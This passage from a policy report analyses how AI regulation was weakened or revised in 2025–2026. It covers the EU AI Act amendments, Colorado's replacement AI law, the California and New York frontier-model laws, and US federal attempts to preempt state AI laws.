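The Commission also dropped the AI Liability Directive, which it had proposed in 2022 to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harmful output. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

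The Commission could do this without a vote in Parliament because the directive had never become law. But to change the AI Act, it had to bring a proposal before legislators, who then restored several protections. Passing the Act had given its supporters a bargaining position that supporters of the liability rules never had. A separate EU law on defective products, passed in 2024, still offers victims some protection. It covers software and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, but it is mainly about injury, damaged property and lost data, and offers little to someone unfairly rejected by a hiring system.

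Legislators cut back the corporate sustainability rules, which had already become law, far more than the AI Act. One of these rules, adopted in 2024, required large companies to look for human-rights and environmental harm in their operations and supply chains, and to act on what they found. The German law firm Gleiss Lutz places the revision of that rule in the same group of omnibus laws as the AI amendment. According to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, the Commission had proposed ten omnibus packages by June 2026.

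The EU postponed the sustainability rules in April 2025, under a measure nicknamed "stop the clock", and cut them back less than a year later. It raised the threshold for the supply-chain law from 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover to 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion. It also dropped the duty to adopt a climate plan and the EU-wide rules on civil liability. The main asset threshold for American banks had also risen fivefold, in 2018.

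Different coalitions may explain part of the difference. In November 2025, the European People's Party passed Parliament's position on the sustainability cuts with votes from groups to its right. On AI, it relied on the Socialists, liberals and Greens, who had helped to write the Act and had reasons to limit how far it was weakened. The sustainability rules also cost a much wider range of companies money, so this comparison can't isolate the coalition's effect.

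Postponing the sustainability rules gave opponents time to narrow them before most companies had to comply. The same could happen to the AI Act, because the AI amendment leaves a similar interval until December 2027 and the Commission is already carrying out a wider "fitness check" of EU digital law that could lead to another revision.

### Why the duties on general-purpose models survived

Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that the amendment did not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models. The companies that asked for a pause in 2025 wanted it to cover these duties too.

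Timing may be part of the reason. The duties had applied since August 2025, so companies had already paid some of the cost, whereas the high-risk duties could still be postponed before they took effect. But timing can't be the whole reason, because legislators also weakened the AI literacy duty, which had applied for even longer. That duty covered almost every company that used AI, which led to many complaints, and it required continuing training, so much of its cost was still to come.

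The lack of a practical excuse for delay was probably more important. The Code of Practice for general-purpose models was ready in July 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral all signed it. No one could say, as with high-risk systems, that companies didn't know what the law required. The duties also fall on a few developers, most of them American, and benefit many European companies that use the models, because developers must tell these customers how their models work. The Commission also had a reason to defend the duties, since it alone enforces them.

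The amendment did remove the Commission's power to adopt a formal act approving the Code and giving it general validity across the EU. The Commission can now only publish an assessment of whether the Code is adequate. Companies that haven't signed the Code must still obey the Act, but the Commission can't bind them to the Code's more detailed commitments through such an act.

For the first year, the Commission couldn't fine anyone for breaking these duties. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, as originally scheduled. It can now demand documents, test models itself, order companies to restrict or withdraw them, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Since then, it has put questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. This is an early step and doesn't imply that either company broke the law, but it does show that the Commission is paying attention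 to two of the most important developers.

Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Unlike the exemption for older high-risk systems, this grace period ends even if the company never changes the model.

How much the Commission does beyond asking questions will depend partly on staffing. It estimated that the AI Office would need the equivalent of 53 full-time posts for the new tasks in its proposal, 15 of them filled by moving existing employees. The final law requires "adequate resources" but gives no number and leaves funding to the annual budget.

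## Repeal, replacement and late bargains in US states

The EU postponed its high-risk duties before they applied, and Colorado repealed its own before any company had to comply. In May 2024, Governor Jared Polis signed SB 24-205, a broad law on AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. Almost exactly two years later, he signed its replacement, SB 26-189. Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic leader in the state senate, was the lead sponsor of both bills.

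### Signed with reservations

Polis had doubts about the 2024 law from the start. The Colorado Sun (2024) reported that he felt able to sign it because it wouldn't take effect until February 2026, which left time for changes. In his signing letter, he urged legislators to "significantly improve" the law (Pluribus News, *Colo. Gov signs AI regulation bill*) and worried about its effect on innovation. In an open letter less than four weeks later (State of Colorado, 2024), Polis, Rodriguez and the attorney general, Phil Weiser, promised to revise the law. They cited local companies' fears about compliance costs, job losses and raising capital, and said they were open to delaying the law.

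Colorado is therefore only a loose example of a turn to competitiveness. Polis later supported a federal moratorium on state AI laws, but he was already worried about growth when he signed the bill. He could accept a costly law because the cost was nearly two years away and he expected legislators to reduce it first. Companies then learned from the open letter that the law was provisional, so they had more reason to lobby than to prepare for it.

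Talks on a revision failed twice in 2025, and in August legislators agreed only to delay the law's start to 30 June 2026. Polis then appointed a working group of companies, consumer advocates, hospitals and school districts, and the group published a draft replacement in March 2026.

On 9 April, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the 2024 law. It argued that designing an AI model is protected speech, and that Colorado was forcing it to rebuild its product around the state's idea of fairness. The US Justice Department, which had set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, moved to join the case on 24 April, claiming that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Three days later, the court suspended enforcement at the request of xAI and Weiser.

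Legislators introduced the replacement on 1 May and passed it within days. The votes were 57–6 and 34–1, according to Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Anti-Discrimination Law Is Dead Before It Ever Took Effect* (2026). The 2024 law had passed by 41–22 and 28–7, as The Sum & Substance's *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* reported at the time.

xAI's lawsuit can't have shaped much of the bill's content, although National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026) suggests that it influenced the narrower approach. The working group published its draft before xAI sued, and Rodriguez said his bill was "98%" the group's proposal in Colorado Politics' *Colorado lawmakers advance rewrite of 2024 law to regulate artificial intelligence* (2026). The suit may still have helped the bill pass. In earlier talks, supporters of the 2024 law knew that it would eventually apply if negotiations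 failed. They lost most of that advantage once the court suspended enforcement.

Rodriguez gave two other reasons in Westword's *"Massive Amounts of Money" Doomed Colorado's Landmark 2024 AI Law, Says Sponsor* (2026): technology companies' spending on lobbying and the Trump administration's opposition to AI regulation. He said of the new bill, "I am not happy with that". But he told CBS News in *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) that the original had been "pretty aggressive".

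### Old and new duties

The table compares two laws from the Colorado General Assembly, *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) and *Senate Bill 26-189*. Both divide responsibility between developers, who make or sell a system, and deployers, the companies that use it to make decisions.

| Subject | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Developers and deployers must take reasonable care | No separate duty; existing discrimination law applies |
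| Risk management | Deployers must run a programme | No duty |
| Impact assessment | Every year, and after major changes | No duty |
| Discovered discrimination | Report to the attorney general within 90 days | No duty |
| Notice before a decision | Given directly to the person where possible | A prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation of an adverse decision | Main reasons, the system's role and the data used | The decision and the system's role, within 30 days; details of the data on request |
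| Correcting personal data | An opportunity to correct errors | Instructions for correcting errors, on request |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, if commercially reasonable, by a trained person who can overrule the system |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the problem until 2030 |
| Start date | 1 February 2026, later 30 June 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

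The biggest loss is the duty to look for discrimination before anyone complains. The 2024 law made employers check for it every year. Suppose a hiring system rejects applicants over 50 twice as often as equally qualified younger ones. A rejected applicant can now find out that software was involved and ask for a human to review the decision, but can't see the pattern without comparing thousands of decisions.

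The new law also drops people's right to be told the main reasons for a decision. In the press release *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*, Colorado Senate Democrats present the bill as serving people who "deserve to know what criteria went into that decision". The law guarantees them only a description of the decision and the system's part in it, although the attorney general's rules may require more detail.

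The new law defines the technology more broadly, covering any software that processes personal data to guide a decision, whether or not it would be called AI. It is narrower in other respects. The software's output must now affect the outcome, whereas under the 2024 law it was enough that the output assisted the decision and could have changed it. Legislators also dropped legal services from the list of covered decisions and exempted most health-care organisations from the main duties, except when they make employment decisions.

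Some of the changes help people affected by these systems. The 2024 law didn't define human review, so an employee who approved whatever the software recommended might have met the requirement. The new law requires a reviewer who considers the evidence and doesn't simply defer to the system. It also confirms that developers can be liable under existing discrimination law, and voids contracts that would make someone else pay for a company's own discrimination.

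National Law Review notes that the exemption for small businesses has gone. Its removal adds little to their duties, because it covered only deployers' risk programmes, impact assessments and public website statements, and legislators removed those requirements for everyone. The main new burden on small deployers is to keep compliance records for three years.

### "Gutted" or made workable

The replacement includes human review and data correction, although Tech Times described it as a notice-only framework and called the original law "gutted." That description also makes the original law sound stronger than its supporters thought it was. In 2024, Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, called the original law's enforcement provisions "very weak" and its small-business exemption too wide.

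PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) takes the opposite view, and an investor on the working group called the bill "a massive improvement". The law firm Jones Walker does not fit clearly on either side. In *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026), the firm stands by its earlier description of Colorado as regulatory "retrenchment", but warns that some remaining duties may be harder to carry out because they apply to individual decisions.

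Whether this was erosion or correction depends largely on what legislators had learned since 2024, and they had learned little about the law's costs or benefits. The Colorado Technology Association, an industry group, had already complained about the broad definition of AI, the vague requirements and the right of appeal before Polis signed the first law. Because that law never applied, nobody could measure what an impact assessment cost or how much discrimination it prevented. The new information was political and legal, since legislators knew by 2026 that the federal government would fight the law in court. That did not show that checking for discrimination was pointless.

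The changes also only partly match the complaints. If the definition was too broad, narrowing it was reasonable. But the 2024 law already exempted most deployers with fewer than fifty employees from its heaviest duties, so concern for small companies doesn't explain why legislators removed those duties for large ones. Removing the duties of care, risk management and assessment was therefore erosion. The clearer standard for human review was a correction that strengthened the law.

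A defender of the compromise could call the comparison unfair, since the 2024 text was never a settled bargain and, by May 2026, might never have been enforced. Consumer advocates on the working group supported the replacement, and Rodriguez said in KUNC's *Colorado's fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law* (2026) that "everybody lost and everybody won". The realistic alternative may have been no protection at all, which is a good argument for accepting the deal but doesn't show that the original duties were unworkable.

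### A start date without enforcement

The new law's duties apply from 1 January 2027, but the attorney general may be unable to enforce them for months. According to Jones Walker, the court's order also covers replacement legislation. xAI has 28 days after Colorado adopts its final rules to ask for an injunction, which would block enforcement while the case continues. The attorney general can't pursue any violation that occurs before the court rules on that request or in the 14 days after the ruling.

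If Colorado adopts the rules on 1 January, xAI files on the last permitted day and the judge takes three months, the attorney general could not act on violations from before mid-May, even after the suspension ended. People could still sue for discrimination under older laws. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, from the privacy group EPIC, notes that the rewrite may have left xAI with little to sue over, which could end the case sooner.

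Bargaining has continued over the rules. In October, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for companies to have at least twelve more months to comply (*Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). Weiser's department offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw objected that this wouldn't bind future decisions, a practical concern because Weiser leaves office in January. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported similar complaints from technology and banking groups, while consumer groups pressed for stronger rules.

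The budget is small too. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the law's first fiscal year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. Violations can bring penalties of up to $20,000 each, but only if they are detected.

Companies wanted a permanent right to fix violations before facing a penalty, but Rodriguez insisted that it expire in 2030, which should make enforcement easier after that. Sunset clauses usually put protections at risk, but this one ends a concession to industry unless companies win a new vote to keep it.

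### Bargaining before signature in California and New York

California and New York settled most disputes over their frontier AI laws before the laws applied to anyone. In 2024, the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to hire independent auditors every year, maintain the ability to shut their models down, and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass deaths. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, had already dropped a proposed new regulator and limited the state's power to sue before harm occurred. Governor Gavin Newsom still vetoed the bill that September. Exactly a year later, he signed Wiener's narrower SB 53.

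New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislative leaders agreed to amend it. New York governors often negotiate such changes, called chapter amendments. The governor signs the bill as passed, and the legislature enacts the changes early in the next session.

| Subject | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE as passed | RAISE after the bargain |
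|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | Over 10²⁶ training calculations costing over $100 million | Over 10²⁶ calculations; most duties only for developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Over 10²⁶ calculations costing over $100 million | Over 10²⁶ calculations and $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Release banned | No ban | Release banned | No ban |
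| Safety plan | Required and published | Required and published | Required and published | Required and published |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

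For a model that cost $1 billion in computing to train, SB 1047 would have allowed a first penalty of $100 million, but only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. SB 53 sets the maximum at $1 million, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company subject to its main duties.

Newsom said he vetoed SB 1047 because it singled out models by size and cost, even though smaller ones might be just as dangerous. SB 53 did little to answer that objection, since it has the same computing threshold. After the veto, Newsom commissioned a group of experts, who recommended more transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, all of which are in SB 53. The experts also saw value in outside evaluation, but legislators removed independent audits from the bill late in the process.

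Politicians in Colorado, California and New York dropped duties to avoid causing harm but kept duties to disclose risks or decisions. Colorado dropped its duty of reasonable care, and the other two dropped a ban on releasing dangerous models. California's change wasn't erosion in the strict sense, because SB 1047 had never become law. The cut to New York's RAISE Act was closer to erosion, but Governor Hochul made the amendments a condition of her signature, so the ban was never part of settled law.

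Having a passed bill to bargain over may have helped New York's legislators. They kept the 72-hour deadline and gained an oversight office within the state's financial regulator, while California's SB 53 created no equivalent office. But New York's legislators also had California's finished law to build on, so comparing the two states can't show how much each advantage helped.

### Laws passed during the turn

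Illinois legislators kept the independent audits that California and New York had dropped. In July 2026, Governor J. B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. According to National Law Review's *Colorado's Revamped AI Law Charts a New Course* (2026), large frontier developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. From 2028, they must also undergo an independent audit every year. A developer that sells its models nationwide would struggle to confine the audit's effects to Illinois, so the state may have restored much of what California and New York gave up. The audit requirement is also SB 315's most vulnerable provision, because opponents have more than a year to seek a postponement before companies start paying for audits.

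Connecticut passed a narrower AI law without first enacting a broad one. Its 2024 bill, which influenced Colorado's, failed after a reported veto threat. In 2026, legislators passed SB 5, which focuses on employment. Mondaq's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, But The FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) says that employers can't use an automated system as a defence to a discrimination claim, and that courts may treat testing for bias as a mitigating factor. The act also protects whistleblowers at frontier developers and regulates chatbots.

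Colorado and Connecticut have ended up with similar rules on discrimination, since Colorado's new law rules out the same defence as Connecticut's. But Connecticut now gives employers more reason to test for bias. Colorado's 2024 law offered a legal defence to companies that followed a recognised risk framework and found and fixed their own violations, but legislators removed that defence along with the duty to assess.

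California returned to outside checks in 2026 with SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 originally proposed that state-approved private bodies certify AI models and that participating developers receive some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405 originally required AI auditors to enrol with the state and follow conduct rules. As introduced, neither bill required developers to be audited, so they were closer to building an auditing profession than to restoring SB 1047's audit mandate.

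These laws show that states kept legislating despite the turn to competitiveness and growth, and even added duties that others had abandoned. But the turn may have led legislators to choose modest bills, to avoid the vetoes and lawsuits that stricter ones had attracted. Virginia's governor vetoed an AI bill as "burdensome" in March 2025, and Texas legislators limited discrimination claims under their law to cases where the discrimination was intentional.

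### Are the narrower laws more stable?

There was no known repeal or major amendment of SB 53 by early December 2026. Its duties began on schedule in January, unlike those of Colorado's first law. But SB 53 had applied for only eleven months, so its survival is weak evidence of durability. A law with a 30% chance of serious weakening each year would have about a 72% chance of lasting that long, compared with 95% for a law with a 5% yearly chance.

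The other narrow laws offer even less evidence. RAISE and Colorado's replacement law don't apply until January 2027, the month Colorado's legislature returns, and the Illinois audits start later. Colorado's business groups were already asking for another delay five months after the rewrite that was supposed to settle their complaints. The Federal Trade Commission has also suggested in a proposed policy statement that federal law may override even the reduced Colorado law.

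Utah's 2024 AI law was mostly about disclosure and far lighter than Colorado's, but legislators still cut it back after companies had begun to comply. When the law had been in force for about a year, they narrowed its disclosure duties and added a safe harbour for companies that follow recognised frameworks.

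## Federal attempts to override state AI laws

Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's AI order on his own authority in January 2025, but he cannot revoke a state law that way. To override one, the federal government needs an act of Congress, a binding rule that Congress has authorised, or a victory in court. Since mid-2025, Trump and his allies in Congress have tried a budget bill, a defence bill, an executive order, a letter, a legislative framework and an agency statement. By early December 2026, none had legally overridden a state AI law, though some had put pressure on state legislators.

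### What outlasted Biden's order

The main safety requirement in Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry. Companies had to tell the government when they were training a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and share the results of their safety tests. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required companies to report regularly. The department hadn't finished the rule when Trump took office, and the reporting requirement ended with the order.

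The parts of the order that lasted were those that others had adopted. The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute still exists under a new name, and Trump's budget office kept the chief AI officers that the order had told federal agencies to appoint. State laws still use the order's computing threshold, though the states had to write their own duties to accompany it.

### Floors and ceilings

The US Constitution makes federal law supreme, so a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it. This is called preemption. It is express when Congress writes into a statute that states may not regulate something, and implied when judges infer this from what Congress has done. Judges may infer it because Congress regulated a field so thoroughly that it left the states no room, as the Supreme Court has held for nuclear safety. They may also infer it because a company can't obey both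 laws or because the state law obstructs Congress's goals. Congress has passed very little law on AI safety, so state laws have hardly anything to conflict with.

When Congress does preempt state law, it can set a floor or a ceiling. Suppose a federal law gives companies ten days to report an accident and a state gives them three. Under a floor, companies in that state must report within three days. Under a ceiling, the state's deadline is void and they have ten days. The federal minimum wage is a floor, and many states require more. Federal meat-inspection law works as a ceiling, since states can't add their own requirements for the slaughterhouses it covers.

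### Two failures in Congress

The first attempt came in 2025, when Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, writes that the moratorium would have displaced all state laws aimed specifically at AI and replaced them with "essentially nothing". Public Citizen, a consumer group, called it "a Big Tech immunity bill" and warned that it threatened state laws against deepfakes, job discrimination and the manipulation of children.

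On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* lists state lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans among its opponents. The margin overstates the Senate's support for state AI laws, because even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading supporter there, voted to remove it once he had lost.

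Supporters tried again that autumn to pass a preemption clause, this time in the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. That attempt also failed (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). The clause would have had full legal force if Congress had passed it in either bill.

### Pressure without a statute

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It told the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. The task force can block a law only by persuading a judge that the law conflicts with an existing federal rule or violates the Constitution, for instance by restricting trade between states.

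The order also tried to discourage states from keeping "onerous" AI laws by making those that did ineligible for part of a $42.5 billion federal broadband programme, namely the money left over after they had paid for building networks. A state could still keep its law if it gave up the money. Congress can attach conditions to federal grants, but a president's power to add new ones is much more doubtful. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, threatened to sue.

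Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, argued within days that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) follows his objections through each later step. On 20 March 2026, the White House published a nonbinding legislative framework that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

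On 1 July, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. The proposal would treat a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. Trump's order had asked the FTC to explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make AI systems alter truthful outputs. The idea is that a developer who adjusts an accurate prediction to avoid discrimination misleads its customers. This argument is weak because the developer could tell customers about the adjustment.

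Even a final FTC policy statement would only record the agency's opinion, which a judge could find persuasive but wouldn't have to follow. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a case about drug labels, the Supreme Court refused to defer to a federal agency that had simply declared state law preempted.

No court had ruled on these theories by late November 2026. In June, Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) described the administration's effort as stalled in the courts, but its examples were threatened lawsuits and objections from state attorneys general. The Justice Department did join xAI's suit against Colorado, but the state replaced its law before a judge could decide whether it was valid.

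### The letter to Utah

The White House had more success in Utah with a letter that had no legal force. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative and former Google sales manager, had introduced HB 286, a bill on AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. It would have required developers with at least $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a safety plan and report incidents to a state office within 15 days. Those with popular chatbots that children were likely to use would also have needed a child-protection plan. The bill would have given whistleblowers a right to sue.

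On 12 February 2026, the White House wrote to the Republican majority leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". A Utah House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) credits the administration with helping to stop it.

The letter probably worked because its recipients belonged to the president's party. Democratic governors were less easily deterred. Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act the same month as Trump's order, and Connecticut and Illinois passed their laws in 2026. Utah's Republican voters didn't punish Fiefia for his bill. In June he beat a sitting state senator in a primary, 69.5% to 30.5%, and he plans to reintroduce the bill in the coming session. A threat from Washington can keep a bill from passing, but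 getting a law repealed is harder because the law stays in force while legislators hesitate.

### The FRONTIER Act

Congress could remove doubt about the legal force of a federal override by passing a statute. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have barred states for three years from regulating how developers build AI models. Unions, consumer groups and a commission of House Democrats rejected it within hours. The sponsors split the draft into 11 bills and in July introduced its rules for frontier developers as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925.

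The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and places more duties on larger companies. Every developer it covers must publish a report on the risks of a new model. A large developer must also publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an independent auditor every year to check that it does. A developer counts as large if over three years it has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI. The very largest, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would face continuous review by a licensed outside organisation.

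In return, the bill would prevent states from imposing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. Under four savings clauses, states could still apply general laws that don't single out AI developers, regulate the companies and people who use AI, protect children, and set rules for AI in their own government offices.

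According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the clause targets the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. But "new" is ambiguous. It could mean any duty that the federal bill doesn't impose, or only duties that states create after Congress acts. Under the second reading, California's SB 53 might survive. Judges would give more weight to the text than to a sponsor's summary.

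| | June draft | Bill introduced in July | Trahan's November proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| State rules displaced | Rules on how developers build AI models | New duties on developers in the three areas | Only rules that protect people less than the bill does |
| Duration | Three years unless Congress renews it | No end date | Full text not yet released |
| Outside checks on developers | Audits every six months for those with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Yearly audits for large developers and continuous review for the largest | Adds audits for AI systems that help build new models |

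A federal duty can replace a state one without weakening protection. The July bill would clearly benefit people in the many states without a frontier law. It would also cover companies that spend heavily on AI but earn too little to face most of California's duties. Its penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day are much higher than California's $1 million per violation. Federal officials could lose interest in enforcing it, but state attorneys general could also bring cases. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) defended this arrangement in its notes on the June draft, saying it ensures that the federal government "isn't a single point of failure".

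That safeguard has a weakness because, under the July bill's provisions on outside reviewers, a federal lawsuit would pause a state's lawsuit over the same violations. A U.S. attorney general who wanted to protect a company could therefore file a weak case and block a stronger state case for as long as the federal one lasted.

The ban on state duties would apply immediately, while large developers would have up to a year to publish their frameworks and arrange their first audits. If the ban covers SB 53, California's developers would be free of some duties they already follow. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, expects the market for licensed reviewers to take years to develop. It also objects that the preemption never expires. Congress could avoid a gap between state and federal duties by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement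 applies.

The same group warns that loose drafting could cause the bill to override state laws on ordinary harms to patients and consumers. The text partly supports this concern. The federal duties cover only frontier developers, but the ban on state duties protects anyone who builds an AI model. The clause on incident reports refers to "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" without limiting them to catastrophic ones. A state might therefore be unable to make a small developer report that its medical chatbot had injured patients, even though the federal bill wouldn't require that report. A court might avoid this result by relying on the clause's heading, which refers to frontier AI.

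The bill also lets the Commerce Department raise the computing threshold by regulation, but only Congress could lower it as training methods improve.

On 19 November, Trahan proposed turning the ban into a floor, so that state laws more protective than the bill would survive. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Obernolte hasn't agreed to the change and that Trahan may go ahead without him. With a floor, courts would have to decide which laws are more protective, and the answer could be unclear. For example, a state might require incident reports within a day but only after a death, while the federal law allows more time but covers near misses. Judges could compare the laws as a whole or one duty at a time. Comparing individual duties would probably preserve more state rules but leave companies with a more complicated mix.

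### One standard or many

The case for a single standard is strongest for frontier models, because a company trains a model once and sells it everywhere. A California rule can change the product that people in Ohio use, although they had no vote on it. If two states require different tests, the developer pays for both and may learn little from the second. Erin Houchin, a Republican who supported the June draft, argued on competitiveness grounds, warning in MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* against falling behind China through a "patchwork of fifty different state laws".

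Matt Schruers runs the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) reports his example of conflicting rules, in which online services must verify users' ages but face limits on the personal data they may collect to do it. Schruers also argued that inconsistent rules fall hardest on small companies, some of which might leave a state altogether. That argument is stronger against conflicting rules on everyday AI products than against frontier laws, which exempt nearly all small companies.

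In November 2025, Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the tech trade group CCIA, estimated that preempting state AI laws would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, which Wagener expects because companies would adopt AI faster. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

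The estimate of $561 billion over ten years comes to about $56 billion a year. Federal taxes take around 17% of national income, so by a rough calculation the estimate implies about $330 billion of extra output a year, or roughly 1% of the American economy. That is a lot to expect from removing state laws, several of which don't yet apply. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, but states enacted only 131 of them. The estimate also covers only the federal budget, so it doesn't measure whether the harm the laws prevent outweighs the burden they impose.

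Defenders of state authority point out that Congress has not passed a comparable law. Fiefia calls the states "laboratories of democracy" whose experiments federal lawmakers can copy. He was one of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states who signed a letter against the June draft's three-year freeze. At the same event as Schruers, he said, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Yet Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. Those risks are the main subject of the FRONTIER Act and of much of his own bill, so he disagrees with the act's sponsors less than he appears to.

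Butler wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and let the courts resolve any direct conflicts. Companies would then have little reason to complain about a patchwork, because obeying the federal law would nearly satisfy every state's law. But industry supports a federal law largely because it would replace the state ones, so companies would have much less reason to support one that only set a floor. Obernolte's reluctance to accept a floor suggests that Republicans may vote for a federal law only if it sets a ceiling.

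Safety rules are more likely to survive under a federal floor than under a ceiling, because state laws remain as a backup. Suppose a federal law and a state law each have a 30% chance of losing their force over some period. If the risks are independent, the chance of losing both is 9%. The real figure would be higher, since the same turn to competitiveness could threaten both, but it would match the 30% risk of relying on the federal law alone only if the two always failed together. Banking shows the risk of a ceiling. In 2004, a federal regulator exempted national banks from many state laws on mortgage lending. After the financial crisis, Congress used the Dodd-Frank Act to limit the regulator's power to do that again.

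A federal statute has one advantage over state laws, which is that it is harder to repeal. Colorado's legislators replaced their law within days, while repealing a federal one usually requires 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature. A federal ceiling might therefore stay on the books longer, but it would depend on one department, run by the president's appointees, to keep it working.

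### After the midterms

In November 2026, Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Without Republican help, they will be four votes short of the 60 needed to end a Senate filibuster. Trump can still veto their bills, and he keeps control of the litigation task force until January 2029.

The outgoing Congress still has to finish another defence bill before the Democrats take over in January. The AI provisions that Lau and colleagues describe in the bill concern chip exports to China, not state laws. The Republican speaker and the Democratic leader in the House both support adding chip restrictions. Congress hadn't settled the final text by 1 December, so it could still add a clause preempting state laws, though there was no sign of one.

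The FRONTIER Act has little time left in this Congress. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a House vote in December. If the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress begins, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Democrats have been clearest about investigations. Their House committee leaders have asked five frontier AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, though the request isn't legally binding. Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, has published principles that include enforceable safety standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. Trahan has drafted a bill that would make developers liable for some harms their systems cause and would not preempt state law. National Law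 Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* finds that Democratic proposals generally treat federal rules as a floor, and concludes that preemption by Congress is now much less likely.

Democratic leaders have not committed to a particular bill. Hakeem Jeffries, the expected speaker, hasn't ruled out a special House committee on AI, but some incoming committee chairs are lobbying against it to protect their jurisdiction. Chuck Schumer, whom Senate Democrats re-elected as their leader on 1 December, hasn't said whether he supports a joint committee of both houses. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described a split in June between Democrats who favoured compromise with Republicans and those who wanted sweeping rules. The party's proposals now range from technical standards to a federal charter for AI companies, like the one for banks.

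The elections may matter sooner in the states. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and full control of six more state governments. They also won the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. Texas already has an AI law, and its new attorney general will decide how vigorously to enforce it.

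## Safety regulators given a duty to promote growth

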